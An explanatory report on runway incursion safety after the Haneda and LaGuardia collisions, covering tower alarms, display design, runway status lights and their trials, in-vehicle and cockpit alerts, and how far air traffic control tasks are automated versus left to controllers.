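Japan chose this approach after the collision. Its Ministry of Land, Infrastructure, Transport and Tourism (MLIT) added a sound to the existing yellow display on 31 October 2024, and planned to add a second level, with its own display and sound for more urgent situations, by the end of March 2026. MLIT's progress slides, *中間取りまとめで提言された対策の進捗状況* (2025), pair the first level with checking the runway and the second with a go-around. When Japan reported on its progress in September 2026, it did not say whether the second level was in use.

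The ministry also adjusted the detection area at each airport. Officials told its review committee that they had heard alerts were now less frequent, but gave no figures, according to the minutes of a December 2024 meeting, MLIT's *第8回「羽田空港航空機衝突事故対策検討委員会」議事概要* (2024). Committee members worried that an over-cautious setting for the second level could lead to a large number of go-around instructions. One also doubted that detection accuracy could improve much in the short term. If so, the ministry can reduce nuisance alerts mainly by starting the alarm later or narrowing the protected area, and either change could delay or hide a real alert.

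### Sound and colour

A sound reaches people wherever they are looking, but a change of colour works only if somebody is looking at the screen. Local controllers spend much of their time looking out of the window, and at Haneda the controller was also watching a colleague's traffic. More yellow screens would not have solved this, since there were already 14.

The Japan Transport Safety Board notes that a similar system at New Chitose, an airport in northern Japan where the defence ministry runs the tower, had already been using three sounds for different degrees of danger since 2013. It's impossible to know whether a sound would have prevented the collision at Haneda, because the controllers distrusted the system and had no set response. But a sound would have begun more than a minute before the impact, and it would have removed one of the controllers' stated reasons for not using the system.

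Sound has disadvantages too. It can drown out a pilot's call, and a needless sound is more annoying than a needless colour change. A tower is also full of voices and loudspeakers. MLIT says it chose the type of sound with the controllers' work in mind and set the volume to suit the tower's background noise.

Controllers can't tell from a plain tone which runway has the problem, and Haneda's monitor covers four. The display can show them if it highlights the runway and the aircraft involved, as Haneda's did. A spoken alarm could name the runway, for example "three four right, check runway" for a caution and "three four right, go around" for a warning. Putting the runway first would let the controllers responsible for other runways return to their own traffic sooner. But speech takes a second or two longer than a tone and is harder to understand while a pilot is talking.

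Pilots might also mistake a spoken "go around" alarm for an instruction if they hear it through the controller's open microphone. "Three four right, conflict" would avoid this, but controllers would have to remember which action it called for. A tower should test the wording with its radios running and with more than one alarm at a time.

For the first ten months after the collision, Japan's transport ministry (MLIT) had controllers watch the radar display full-time so that nobody would overlook a warning. It ended the arrangement when it introduced the warning sound. In December 2025 a committee member asked whether anyone had evaluated the change. Officials replied that tower controllers had assessed it and were responding reliably, according to MLIT's *第9回「羽田空港航空機衝突事故対策検討委員会」議事概要* (2025), the minutes of that meeting. This is encouraging but fairly weak evidence, because the minutes include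 no response times or counts of alerts or missed alerts.

### A set response to each alarm

If a rule sets the response to an alarm, the controller doesn't lose time deciding whether to respond. Where US rules leave the response to the controller's judgement, a tower could still specify a first step, such as looking at the runway and saying aloud what is on it.

Japan's review committee wanted detection settings to vary between airports but the response to an alarm to be the same everywhere. That seems right, because no single setting would suit every airport's runway layout and sensors, and a controller who moves to another tower should not have to learn a new meaning for the same alarm. The committee also wanted the response rule to account for how controllers in a tower divide their work. MLIT officials said they would consider both a rule and training so that controllers could follow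 it.

When everyone can hear an alarm, no one in particular is responsible for acting on it, so the rule should name the person who must act, normally the local controller for that runway, and say who takes over if that person is talking or doesn't respond. It should also cover people outside the tower. At Haneda, the coordinator in the radar room had seen that the runway was occupied but asked about the jet, which was behaving normally. A standard phrase such as "three four right occupied" would have drawn attention to the runway. The committee also said that the ministry needed to consider how a radar controller who notices something wrong should tell the tower.

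A strict rule makes controllers act on alarms even when they have good reason to think the alarms are wrong. If the go-around alarm is often needless, they will resent the rule and may delay following it. The ministry planned to fine-tune the second level with the controllers and run it in shadow mode before putting it into service. MLIT officials said they would reconsider the starting date if they found defects. Testing first is sensible because a mandatory response is much easier to defend once controllers have seen that the alarm is usually right.

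### What the display should show

An alarm is a last resort, and a good display should help controllers avoid needing it. Take the driver of the maintenance truck who asks to cross the runway. To answer safely, the controller has to know several things, and each one suggests something for the display:

| Question for the controller | What to show | Possible mistake without it |
|---|---|---|
| Is anything on the runway? | The position and call sign of each aircraft and vehicle | Overlooking an aircraft in the dark |
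| Who has permission to use it? | Every clearance still in force | Forgetting an earlier landing clearance |
| When is the next arrival? | Seconds until it reaches the threshold | Misjudging a fast aircraft |
| Is the runway open? | A mark along the full length of a closed runway | Treating an empty runway as available |
| Is there anything unidentified? | A distinct symbol for an unknown object | Overlooking a truck without a transmitter |
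| Is the picture reliable? | The age of old data and any gaps in coverage | Taking an old position for a current one |

The display should distinguish an occupied runway from a conflict. A busy runway is occupied for much of the day, and if the display used its warning colour whenever the runway was occupied, controllers would soon stop noticing it. A neutral colour could show that something is on the runway, with yellow or red only when another movement makes this dangerous.

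Showing each aircraft's clearance next to its position could expose a misunderstanding like the one at Haneda, where the controller expected the Coast Guard aircraft to wait at holding point C5. A "hold" label on an aircraft already past the holding line would have made the contradiction visible. If nobody has entered an instruction, the label should read "no clearance recorded".

For the next arrival, time to the threshold is more useful than distance. An aircraft 1.5 nautical miles from the threshold will reach it in 39 seconds at 140 knots, but in 54 seconds at 100 knots. For a crossing far down the runway, the time until the arrival reaches the crossing point may be more useful. The display should show which point the countdown refers to.

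Alerting rules may leave out unidentified objects, as happened with the fire trucks at LaGuardia, but the display should still show them to the controller. A question mark at the edge of a runway might be a reflection from a puddle, and the controller can check by looking out of the window or making a radio call.

The age of the data matters more for fast objects than for parked ones. If the last report from a truck is 5 seconds old and the truck was moving at 10 metres a second, it could now be 50 metres from its reported position, on the far side of a runway 45 metres wide. The display could fade the symbol and show the age in seconds, or draw a circle that grows until a new report arrives. The circle is more informative because it shows whether the truck could have reached the runway, but it would be less suitable in crowded areas, where circles would overlap.

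For the runway as a whole, the display needs at least three states: occupied, nothing detected and unknown. The second shouldn't be called "clear", because some systems can't detect a truck without a transmitter. If a sensor fails, the affected part of the runway should change to unknown. Otherwise, the display would look the same as it does when the runway is empty.

### The case for showing less

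Every extra item on the display takes the controller's attention from something else. If a controller looks at the display six times a minute for two seconds each time, that takes a fifth of the minute. If extra symbols make each look last three seconds, the share rises to 30 percent. During those looks, the controller could miss an aircraft moving outside the window. Controllers also have to type in some of the information, which takes their eyes off the runway too.

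Haneda partly supports this objection. The tower display already showed the two most important facts, that an aircraft was on the runway and that a jet was about to land on it. More labels and colours could have made those facts harder to find. According to MLIT's minutes, one member of Japan's review committee warned that future systems would be more complex and asked the ministry to check with working controllers that people could still understand them.

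But the view from the window also has limits. The collision happened more than an hour after sunset. Investigators returned to the tower in January 2024 and September 2025 to check how well aircraft and their lights can be seen from it, and the Japan Transport Safety Board is still analysing the results. A good display matters more when a controller can't see a dark aircraft against the runway lights than it does in daylight.

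Another person can take on some of the work. Since April 2025, seven major Japanese airports have had an extra controller who coordinates with the ground and radar controllers and enters landing and take-off information into the system. In interviews in November 2025, controllers told MLIT that this let the local controller concentrate on looking outside and planning, and that the new colleague served as a second pair of eyes and ears. A committee member asked whether splitting up the job might create new risks, since one person used to have the whole plan in mind. MLIT said it had found no such problem but would keep watching for one.

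The display can also be selective. Occupancy, the next arrival and any conflict should always be visible. The age of a track can stay hidden while reports are arriving normally, and appear once they are a few seconds late. Clearances for aircraft still far from the runway can also stay hidden, but a landing clearance should remain on the screen from when the controller gives it until the aircraft has left the runway. A closed runway should stay marked as long as it is closed, because a controller is most likely to forget the closure when nothing has happened there for an hour.

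## Should warnings also go straight to pilots and drivers?

A tower alert reaches a driver only through a controller, who has to notice it, work out what is wrong, wait for a gap on the radio and speak. The driver then has to hear the call and recognise who it is for. At LaGuardia, the fire crew did not realise that the controller's orders to stop were meant for them, according to Daleo (2026), in *3 Phoenix Airports to Test Runway Safety System for Ground Vehicles*.

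A warning sent straight to the driver skips most of these steps, but it also gives the driver a second source of instructions, which may contradict the controller's.

### A time budget

Suppose the maintenance truck drives past the hold-short line at 10 metres a second without a clearance. The runway is 45 metres wide, and its edge is 60 metres beyond the line. The tower's alarm starts as the truck crosses the line, and red lights in the pavement come on at the same moment. The controller takes as long to respond as in the earlier example, and the driver needs 2 seconds to react and 4 to brake:

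| Step | Alarm in the tower | Red lights in front of the driver |
|---|---|---|
| Controller notices the alarm | 3 seconds | – |
| Controller looks and decides | 5 seconds | – |
| Controller speaks | 4 seconds | – |
| Driver reacts | 2 seconds | 2 seconds |
| Truck brakes to a stop | 4 seconds | 4 seconds |
| Total time | 18 seconds | 6 seconds |
| Distance past the line | 160 metres | 40 metres |

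The truck stops 20 metres short of the runway with the lights, but with the tower alarm it crosses the whole runway before stopping. If another transmission blocks the radio for 5 seconds, the truck travels a further 50 metres before the tower's warning stops it. The times are only illustrative, but most of the difference comes from the 12 seconds the controller takes, and a better alarm could shorten only part of that.

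Many real conflicts leave too little time for a controller to relay a warning. MIT Lincoln Laboratory, the research centre that developed runway status lights for the FAA, studied 1,369 runway incursions, in which an aircraft, vehicle or person was wrongly on a runway, at US airports from 1997 to 2000. In 167 of them, aircraft came within 100 feet of each other at dangerous speeds. Only about a fifth of those 167 developed slowly enough for a controller to get an alert and resolve the problem, according to Eggert, Howes and colleagues in *Operational Evaluation of Runway Status Lights*. In most cases, much less than 30 seconds passed between the first sign of trouble and the collision or near miss.

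In a typical slow conflict, an aircraft is cleared to land on a runway where another is waiting to take off, while in a typical fast one, an aircraft taxis in front of another that is already taking off. At New York's JFK airport in July 2005, a Boeing 767 missed a turn in rain and fog and crossed a runway in front of a departing cargo jet, which lifted off early and cleared it by less than 100 feet. Software that uses only position data can't give the tower much warning of a fast conflict like this.

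Eggert and colleagues estimated that status lights would warn at least one crew in about 65 percent of incursions, and that lights and tower alerts together would deal with about 85 percent, which is a good argument for having both.

The table may flatter the lights, because it assumes that the driver sees them at once. Kuffner and Hwoschinsky (2007), in *Runway Status Lights (RWSL) DFW THLs and SAN RELs Human Factors Results*, include a timed transcript from Dallas/Fort Worth in July 2007. Red lights came on in front of an airliner that had just received its take-off clearance. It began to roll 11 seconds later, and another 17 seconds passed before the crew told the tower that they were stopping. (The crew had probably started braking before they spoke.)

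### How the lights work

Entrance lights face anyone about to enter or cross a runway from a taxiway. They form a red line along the middle of the taxiway, from the hold-short line to the edge of the runway, with one more light at the runway's centre. Takeoff hold lights face an aircraft lined up for departure. They form two rows, one on each side of the runway's centreline, that extend 1,500 feet ahead of the aircraft.

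The software uses the airport's surface surveillance, but it has no access to the radio and doesn't know who has a clearance. It therefore infers what each aircraft is doing from how it moves. It classifies the aircraft as stopped, taxiing, taking off or landing, for example, and estimates where it could be in the next 20 to 30 seconds. The current settings are in the FAA's *Runway Status Lights*:

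| Event | Entrance lights |
|---|---|
| A departing aircraft reaches 30 knots | All those ahead of it come on |
| It leaves the ground | All go off |
| An arriving aircraft is about a mile from the threshold | All those along the runway come on |
| It slows to about 80 knots | Only those it could reach within 30 seconds stay on |
| It slows to about 34 knots | All go off |

Airports can adjust the settings for arrivals. If the lights come on when an aircraft flying at 140 knots is a nautical mile out, a driver has about 25 seconds before it arrives. Some pilots at San Diego thought this was too late, and the developers decided to switch on the lights at two taxiways when the arrival was 2 nautical miles out. An earlier setting protects slower crossings but also stops drivers who could have crossed safely. Even 2 miles would probably have been too late at Haneda, where the Coast Guard aircraft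 crossed the line about 65 seconds before the jet was due at the threshold. At 140 knots, the jet would have been about 2.5 miles away.

Takeoff hold lights need more information than entrance lights. They come on only if one aircraft is in position to take off, or has started to, and another aircraft or a vehicle is on the runway or about to enter it. The software must therefore track slow and stationary objects reliably. Entrance lights depend mainly on fast aircraft, which are easier to track, so the developers tested the entrance lights first.

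Neither kind is designed to warn a crew that is about to land on an occupied runway. AviationPros' *Final Approach Runway Occupancy Signal (FAROS) Operational Evaluation Underway* describes a trial at Dallas/Fort Worth that used the approach guidance lights beside the runway to give this warning. The idea came from a 1991 collision at Los Angeles that killed 34 people.

### Why the lights go out early

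The entrance lights at each taxiway are designed to go out 2 to 3 seconds before an aircraft on the runway reaches that taxiway. This allows for anticipated separation, in which controllers may give a clearance slightly early because they expect the runway to be free by the time anyone moves onto it. If the lights stayed red until the aircraft had passed, drivers would have to refuse many well-timed clearances. One runway at Dallas/Fort Worth can have about 500 crossings a day, so the delays would accumulate.

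The early switch-off is safe if the driver starts from the hold-short line. An aircraft moving at 60 metres a second is 120 to 180 metres, or 2 to 3 seconds, from the crossing point when the lights go out. Even if the truck instantly drove off at 10 metres a second, it would need 6 seconds to reach the edge of the runway, and the aircraft would have passed at least 3 seconds earlier.

Anticipated separation is also a strong reason not to treat dark lights as permission to proceed, because an aircraft may still be approaching at high speed. After the San Diego trial, Kuffner and Hwoschinsky recommended that pilots' training explain this.

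### The tests at Dallas/Fort Worth

An early version of the runway status lights at Boston in the 1990s gave too many false signals, largely because the radar merged separate objects and picked up reflections. The developers tried again at Dallas/Fort Worth after surveillance improved. They first ran the system in shadow mode in 2003 and 2004, with the lights shown only on a screen in the tower. Supervisors compared the screen with the traffic outside and the clearances on the radio (Kuffner, 2005, *RWSL Background Information*).

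The live test of the entrance lights ran from March to May 2005 on one runway, used mostly for departures. It covered about 27,000 landings and take-offs and 36,000 crossings. In about 30 percent of the crossings, the lights ahead were red at some point. Software searched the recordings for anything unusual, and analysts replayed the doubtful cases, listening to the radio calls where timing was tight.

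They found 114 errors. About half were false activations, in which the lights were on when they should have been off, and 40 percent were missed detections, in which the lights were off when they should have been on. The rest were interference, in which red lights got in the way of a safe crossing. A light that went out four seconds or more after the controller finished giving the clearance counted as interference, even if the aircraft wasn't ready to move.

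The system met its goals for missed detections and interference but not for false activations, which happened about once every 470 landings or take-offs, when the goal was once every 2,000. Most happened when nobody was there to see them, and the system came close to the goal if we count only those that somebody could see. Eight months later, the overall error rate had fallen from about one in 240 to less than one in 400.

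Of the 220 pilots who completed a survey, 92 percent thought the lights would help reduce incursions. These pilots were volunteers, so the figure may be too high for pilots in general. Almost all of them (98 percent) said they would not cross red lights, but only 89 percent said they would not treat dark lights as permission to go. Observers saw no pilot make that mistake.

Takeoff hold lights had more problems. In June 2007, rain produced a false track, and four crews took off over red lights. One of them had first reported the lights and received a second clearance. Around the same time, three other crews crossed red entrance lights without calling the tower, after the software mistook a vehicle on the runway for a departing aircraft. The traffic that the lights indicated didn't exist, so none of the seven crews was in danger from it, but they had not followed the procedure. False tracks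 from rain also caused the rejected takeoff a month later.

Some crews may not have noticed the takeoff hold lights. In the survey, 13 percent of pilots said the lights weren't conspicuous enough, and some confused them with the red centreline lights near the end of a runway. The developers replaced the single row of 11 lights with two rows of 16.

### Have the lights reduced incursions?

The test runway had ten incursions in the 29 months before the trial and three in the 29 months after it began, according to the DOT Office of Inspector General's *FAA's Implementation of Runway Status Lights* (2008). If the lights had no effect, a split at least this favourable would happen by chance about one time in 20. The developers had also chosen the intersections partly for their history of problems, and incursions at such places tend to fall anyway after an unusually bad period.

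In a larger comparison of the 15 airports that had the lights in 2017, the average incursion rate fell by 52 percent and the lights made 15,484 "potential saves", according to the FAA's *Runway Status Lights Now Fully Operational* (2019). The second figure can't be a count of prevented accidents, because in the early 2000s the whole country had about one incursion a day and one serious runway collision every two years. Most of those events would probably have ended harmlessly without the lights.

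The FAA's runway safety manager, James Fee, was more cautious. He credited the lights with making incursions less severe but acknowledged that part of their effect was hard to prove, according to Aviation Week's *FAA Says RWSL Reducing Severity Of Incursions*. The lights probably help, because their mechanism is simple and they have exposed mistakes in documented cases, but the size of the benefit is much less certain.

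### When the lights contradict the controller

The rule for drivers has four cases:

| | Lights red | Lights off |
|---|---|---|
| Driver has a clearance | Stop and tell the tower | Check the runway and cross |
| Driver has no clearance | Wait | Wait |

The driver may cross only if the controller has given permission and the red lights are off. If the lights are on, the driver must wait, even with a clearance.

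The hardest case is the top left one, which the fire crew at LaGuardia faced. A driver in this position has just heard a controller permit this exact crossing. The lights may also have been red for the last three aircraft while the driver waited, so seeing them red again would not seem unusual.

The driver might be right to suspect the lights, although they are generally very reliable. At Dallas/Fort Worth in 2005, around 10,800 crossings involved red lights, and people saw wrongly lit ones only about 28 times. The lights do much better than the runway alarms discussed earlier because they respond to fast traffic, which is common, whereas real conflicts are rare. But controllers seldom clear anyone into danger, so when a light contradicts a clearance, the light is more likely than usual to be wrong. The test produced about 13 observed cases of interference in three months, while Eggert and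 colleagues report only a few cases where red lights led a crew or controller to reconsider a clearance.

The rule is still right, because a needless stop at the hold-short line delays an aircraft by perhaps half a minute, while a wrong decision to cross can kill people. At Dallas/Fort Worth, a pilot once questioned a clearance because the lights were red, and the controller cancelled it, along with another aircraft's clearance to land.

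Stopping isn't always safe once a vehicle or aircraft is past the line. The FAA instructs drivers to get clear immediately and notify the tower if the lights come on while they are entering the runway. Pilots who can't safely stop, for instance late in a take-off, must use their own judgement and call the tower as soon as they can.

A driver can help the controller understand the problem quickly by giving the place and the reason in one call. The FAA's example is "holding short of runway 36 Left at Echo due to red lights", said after the name of the ground controller's position and the vehicle's call sign. "Unable to cross" would be worse, because the controller might think the truck had broken down. The controller may not have a display of the lights, so the driver's call could be the first sign of a conflict. The controller should then check the runway before repeating the clearance, since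 repeating it only puts more pressure on the driver.

If the lights are stuck on red, it is better to send the truck another way or have the supervisor switch off the system than to give the driver a second clearance. Controllers at Dallas/Fort Worth could tell drivers to disregard the lights if a quick, safe crossing was possible, but this taught drivers that the rule to stop at red could be waived. The FAA's current instructions to drivers include no such exception. Supervisors may switch off the system if they think it is unsafe or is holding up traffic, but they must then tell pilots through an official notice and the airport's recorded information broadcast.

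Drivers are easier to train than pilots. Dallas/Fort Worth airport could document that every driver allowed near the runways had completed a computer course. American Airlines alone had more than 12,000 pilots, and the developers had to rely on chart pages, emails and the airlines' regular training to reach pilots. Drivers would benefit from receiving a clearance in a simulator while the lights are red, because they will rarely meet this combination at work. Walsh reports that the Senate bill on airport vehicles would give a task force a year to recommend best practices for driver training.

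### Warnings inside the vehicle or cockpit

The simplest device for a vehicle is a runway incursion warning system, which sounds an alarm when the driver is near or inside a runway's protected area. It can be a separate unit or a smartphone app. Since October 2024, the FAA's *Program Guidance Letter (PGL) 24-01* (2024) has allowed US airports that qualify for federal airport grants to use those grants to buy any number of these systems for their own vehicles.

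These systems respond to the vehicle's position and don't need to detect aircraft. They help a driver who is lost in fog but are less useful to one who has a clearance, because the alarm sounds at every permitted crossing and the driver expects it. The tablet in the LaGuardia fire truck had the same limitation. A VMAT doesn't show the driver the traffic either, and the federal grants for VMATs exclude equipment that receives other vehicles' signals.

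SURF-A, a cockpit alert system from Honeywell Aerospace, predicts collisions from GPS and the positions that other aircraft and vehicles broadcast. It gives pilots a spoken warning and the message "Traffic on runway" about 30 seconds before a predicted collision, and again at about 15 seconds. In autumn 2025 Honeywell flew a reconstruction of an incident in fog at Austin, where a cargo jet almost landed on an airliner. SURF-A could have given the cargo pilots another 28 seconds, according to AviationPros' *This New Tech Could Help Prevent Future Runway Crashes*.

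The Austin incident suited SURF-A well because the airliner was already on the runway and had a transponder. The fire truck at LaGuardia had no transmitter, so SURF-A could not have detected it. Even if the truck had carried one, the warning might have come too late. According to preliminary data, the truck received clearance only 12 seconds before the jet touched down, and software can't predict a collision 30 seconds ahead if the truck hasn't started to move. In such a case, warning the driver is better, because a truck moving slowly can stop within a few metres.

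Honeywell and the city of Phoenix plan to study this by putting SURF-A in ground vehicles at three airports. The in-vehicle tests were due to run from October to the end of 2026, according to CAPA's *uAvionix Corporation launches Surface Ops for airport vehicle operators*. The cockpit version is a little further along. In July 2026 Honeywell expected FAA certification on several Boeing models to begin in the last quarter of the year and continue into 2027. Aeromexico intends to be the first airline to use it and to install it on more than 100 aircraft. Nobody will know how often it gives needless warnings until it is in regular service. A needless warning during a landing could lead to an unnecessary go-around.

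### Cost, coverage and interference

Runway status lights are expensive, and installers have to bore into runways and taxiways that airports want to keep open. All 20 planned US airports had them by October 2019, and the number is still 20. AVweb's *FAA Seeks Input on Cost-Effective Runway Safety Lights* reports that the FAA has since asked manufacturers for cheaper alternatives that need less construction and could be ready for up to 50 more airports within two or three years. Airports can save money by installing the wiring when they rebuild a runway for other reasons.

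An airport without the lights can still equip its vehicles, and an airline can use cockpit alerts at every airport it serves. To get SURF-A, Aeromexico only needs to add software to equipment its Boeing 737s already carry. But these alerts work only for traffic that broadcasts its position, so nobody gets an alert about an unequipped truck.

The lights can also miss hazards. At Dallas/Fort Worth, the software ignored radar during rain to avoid false tracks, so a vehicle without a transponder could enter the runway without triggering the takeoff hold lights. The lights work without the controller, but at 19 of the 20 airports they get their data from ASDE-X, which also drives the tower's alerts. A sensor fault could therefore affect both.

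A false red light stops traffic that controllers have cleared, so they could reasonably object that automatic lights interfere with their work. The rejected take-off in July 2007 delayed the flight by about seven minutes and left an aircraft stopped on an active runway. Such events seem to have been rare. The DOT Office of Inspector General found that the lights did not add to controllers' workload or disturb the flow of traffic, and the local controllers' union representative agreed. However, that was at an airport where the developers were on hand to fix problems, and the auditors warned the FAA not to lose the developers' expertise when it installed the lights elsewhere.

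Showing controllers the status of the lights would remove one source of confusion. The developers originally expected to mark the lights with red symbols on a tower display. To avoid clutter, the display could show a symbol only at an intersection where the lights are red and someone has been cleared to cross. The controller could then correct a mistaken clearance without waiting for the driver to call, but only if the clearance was already in the computer.

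## Which tasks should software take, and which should stay with the controller?

The red lights at a runway entrance come on automatically, but a truck driver still needs a controller's spoken permission to cross. Many other tasks fall between these two, and software could do part or all of them.

### Stages and levels of automation

In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) divide a task into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Designers can automate each stage to a different level, so a tower may have fully automatic sensors while the controller makes every decision. They argue that designers should choose these levels carefully because automation changes what people do as well as taking over some of their work.

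For choosing an action, the National Research Council panel that studied air traffic control in 1998 used a scale of ten levels. The examples in this table apply it to a truck waiting to cross a runway:

| Level | What the software does about the truck |
|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing; the controller works out the crossing alone |
| 2 | Lists every place and time at which the truck could cross |
| 3 | Shows the best two or three |
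| 4 | Suggests one |
| 5 | Sends that clearance to the driver if the controller approves |
| 6 | Sends it after a countdown unless the controller cancels it |
| 7 | Sends it at once, then tells the controller |
| 8–10 | Sends it and tells the controller only on request (8), only if the software's own rules call for it (9), or never (10) |

A human-in-the-loop design can go as far as level 5. At level 6, a controller who does nothing has consented.

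The National Research Council panel recommended high levels of automation for tasks with little uncertainty and risk. For riskier tasks, it recommended no higher than level 4, with the controller carrying out the software's suggestion by voice or by hand. Handing an aircraft to another controller is low-risk because the result is easy to predict. Issuing a clearance is riskier because the pilot may be unable to comply or may follow it incorrectly. The panel allowed higher levels for risky tasks only if the design kept controllers alert, informed and in practice, and let them recover from a failure.

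The panel also judged that software that learns was not yet ready for operational use. Such software has improved greatly since 1998, but the panel's point about risk still holds because a driver can mishear a correct clearance or turn at the wrong taxiway.

### Five runway tasks

Applied to the runway, the scheme and the panel's advice suggest these limits:

| Task | Main stage | How far to automate |
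|---|---|---|
| Detecting that the runway is occupied | Gathering information | Fully, with gaps in coverage marked |
| Predicting a conflict | Analysing information | Fully, including the alarm |
| Proposing a crossing route | Choosing an action | Level 4 |
| Granting the crossing | Choosing an action and carrying it out | Level 4, with the controller speaking the clearance |
| Ordering a stop | Choosing an action and carrying it out | Level 7 for red lights at the hold-short line; level 4 elsewhere |

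The first two tasks suit software because people are bad at them. According to the panel, controllers, among other weaknesses, tend to miss rare events and see what they expect to see, and they have trouble projecting several flight paths forward and remembering one thing while working on another. At Haneda, the local controller expected the Coast Guard aircraft to be waiting at the holding point, and its presence on the runway was a rare event.

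Proposing a route and granting a runway crossing carry different risks. If the software proposes a bad route, the controller can reject it and lose only a few seconds. Once the driver has a clearance and starts moving, the controller has to get a second message through to cancel it.

Ordering a stop is harder to classify. A red light at the hold-short line has predictable, mild consequences, so by the panel's reasoning, using one to order a stop is a low-risk task. If it were classed as high-risk, as it first appears to be, the panel's limit would rule out automatic lights. Where the tower has no display of the lights, they work above level 7, because the controller gets no indication that they are on. The consequences of stopping a vehicle that is already close to the runway, or an aircraft that is taking off, are much less predictable.

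Jamieson and Skraaning, who study how people work with automation, agree with a fellow researcher that models of stages and levels like this one may not match what operators do in complex systems. The stages also affect one another. *Towards Human-Automation Teamwork in Shared En-Route Air Traffic Control* (De Rooij, Tisza and colleagues, 2022) cites research in which software found the conflicts and controllers solved them. The controllers knew less about the traffic and chose poorer solutions, apparently because they no longer did the searching that had kept them informed. The table is therefore more useful as a checklist for designers than as a prediction of how a tower will perform.

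### Four ways to share the work

The traditional approach is to raise the level of automation for all flights together. At level 4, a ground controller might get two or three suggestions a minute. The controller would read each one, look at the taxiway, and then speak the instruction or change it. At level 7, the software would send the instructions and the controller would mostly watch. According to *Human-Automation Flight Allocation in Shared Air Traffic Control* (de Rooij, 2025), a doctoral thesis at Delft University of Technology, research has widely shown that this approach causes controllers to lose track of the traffic, get sudden bursts of work, fall out of practice and become bored.

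The thesis examines an alternative in which software takes full charge of some flights and the controller keeps the rest. Maastricht Upper Area Control Centre is developing a system like this for simple, routine flights. The centre handles traffic above 24,500 feet over Belgium, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and part of Germany.

Controllers at Maastricht spend much of a shift comparing pairs of aircraft. They check heights first, then directions, and consider speeds only if heights and directions leave doubt. If software took the routine flights, controllers would make these comparisons mainly for the complicated ones. But they would also have to watch for mixed conflicts, which are conflicts between an aircraft the controller directs and one the software directs.

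De Rooij and colleagues describe three ways to handle a mixed conflict, in which the controller handles one aircraft and the software handles the other. First, the controller can solve it, or hand over their aircraft so that the software can. Second, the software can propose a solution, which takes effect when the controller accepts it or when a countdown ends without a rejection. Third, the software can steer its own aircraft around the controller's, which saves the controller work but can be inefficient because only one aircraft moves. De Rooij and colleagues want the controller to explicitly accept any proposal that would redirect an aircraft the controller is handling.

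Most of the Maastricht controllers who tried sharing traffic with software in a simulator rejected a split by area, with software running one sector and a person the next. They preferred to divide flights by how much each one interacted with others. That would be difficult on a runway, where almost everything interacts. One jet can pass well above another at 30,000 feet, but a truck and a landing jet need the same pavement. If software handled the landings and the controller handled the vehicles, every crossing could bring an aircraft under software control into conflict with a vehicle under human control.

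A third approach changes the division of work as the workload changes. Veyrié, Kebir and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting operational requirements for transparent adaptive automation strategies in air traffic control*, describe an assistant for controllers of high-altitude traffic, developed in a European project called CODA. It has three modes, each with its own rule about authority:

| Mode | What the assistant does | What the controller must do |
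|---|---|---|
| Manual | Monitors and informs | Everything else |
| Proactive-Light | Recommends taking over a task | Approve before anything happens |
| Proactive-Strong | Takes over the task and says so | Veto within a few seconds, or let it go ahead |

The assistant rates the traffic, the number of pending tasks and the controller's mental state (estimated from signs such as heart activity and eye movements) as 1, 2 or 3, for low, medium or high. A high rating for mental state means that the controller needs more help. Each of the three gets a score that combines its present rating with a forecast:

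score = *w* × present rating + (1 − *w*) × forecast rating

Here *w* is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much current conditions count relative to the forecast. If *w* is 0.5, and traffic is medium now but forecast to be high, the traffic score is 2.5. The highest of the three scores determines the mode. To keep the mode from switching too often, the assistant uses a higher threshold for stepping up than for stepping down, and the score has to stay past the threshold for a minimum time. If moving up takes a score of 2.5 and moving down takes 1.5, a score of 2 leaves the mode unchanged. The assistant can't enter Proactive-Strong without a reliable estimate of the controller's mental state.

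In a busy few minutes, several aircraft might be about to arrive while the controller still has two handovers to coordinate and routine information to pass on. In Proactive-Light, the controller sees which tasks the assistant could take and approves or rejects each one. In Proactive-Strong, a task moves to the assistant's side of the screen with a short reason, and the controller can take it back.

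This design lets software act on its own most when the controller has the least attention to spare for a veto. Veyrié and colleagues limit the danger by excluding any task that keeps aircraft apart. For example, the assistant may help with a speed change to smooth traffic flow, but not to separate two aircraft. It also leaves alone any flight in a suspected conflict. Under these rules, a runway crossing would always stay with the controller.

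The two experienced controllers who reviewed the final prototype found the 5-second veto window much too short. They said 10 seconds would be better and 15 better still, and they wanted to be able to reclaim a task until the assistant had started on it. Their objection makes sense because a controller who has just begun a 4-second radio call would have only 1 second left to veto. But two people's opinions can't establish the right length, and the study did not measure the assistant's effect on workload or safety.

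The fourth approach is close to full automation. In *Towards Full ATC Automation for Aircraft Ground movement*, Nöhren, Schaper and Tyburzy describe AutoTraMICS, a prototype from the German Aerospace Center (DLR) that does the ground controller's job in a simulation based on Hamburg Airport. It plans each aircraft's taxi route and sends the instructions as text messages. They chose ground control partly because a taxiing aircraft, unlike one in flight, can stop if something goes wrong.

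The controller becomes a supervisor who, for most of each minute, watches the traffic, a list of instructions that the software is about to send, and an indicator of whether the software is still handling the traffic. A warning appears if an aircraft leaves its planned route. In the mode intended for tests with controllers, the supervisor also manually coordinates runway crossings with the tower's local controller and resolves conflicts that the software can't, such as two aircraft stuck nose to nose. If the software has severe problems, the supervisor can switch it to manual mode, in which it only suggests routes.

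The DLR prototype is the only one of these designs that covers an airport surface. It leaves out all ground vehicles and its simulated position data are always accurate, so it provides no evidence yet on how it would handle fire trucks or lost tracks. Stopping is a good response only on a taxiway. An aircraft that stops on a runway may be in the path of the next arrival, so it was sensible to keep runway crossings manual.

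The German design also conflicts with the FAA's human factors design standard, which requires an active role for users at any level of automation because people can't stay aware of a system's state by watching passively. The crossings and deadlocks that the design leaves to its supervisor may be too few to keep that person ready. A better arrangement might let software run the quiet taxiways while the controller keeps directing everything near a runway.

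### Does the controller really decide?

All four approaches leave a person formally in charge, but that person may not be able to intervene in practice. According to *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), people can intervene only if they understand that something is wrong and have enough control to change it. A controller therefore needs enough time and information to understand the problem, an alternative, and the authority to choose it.

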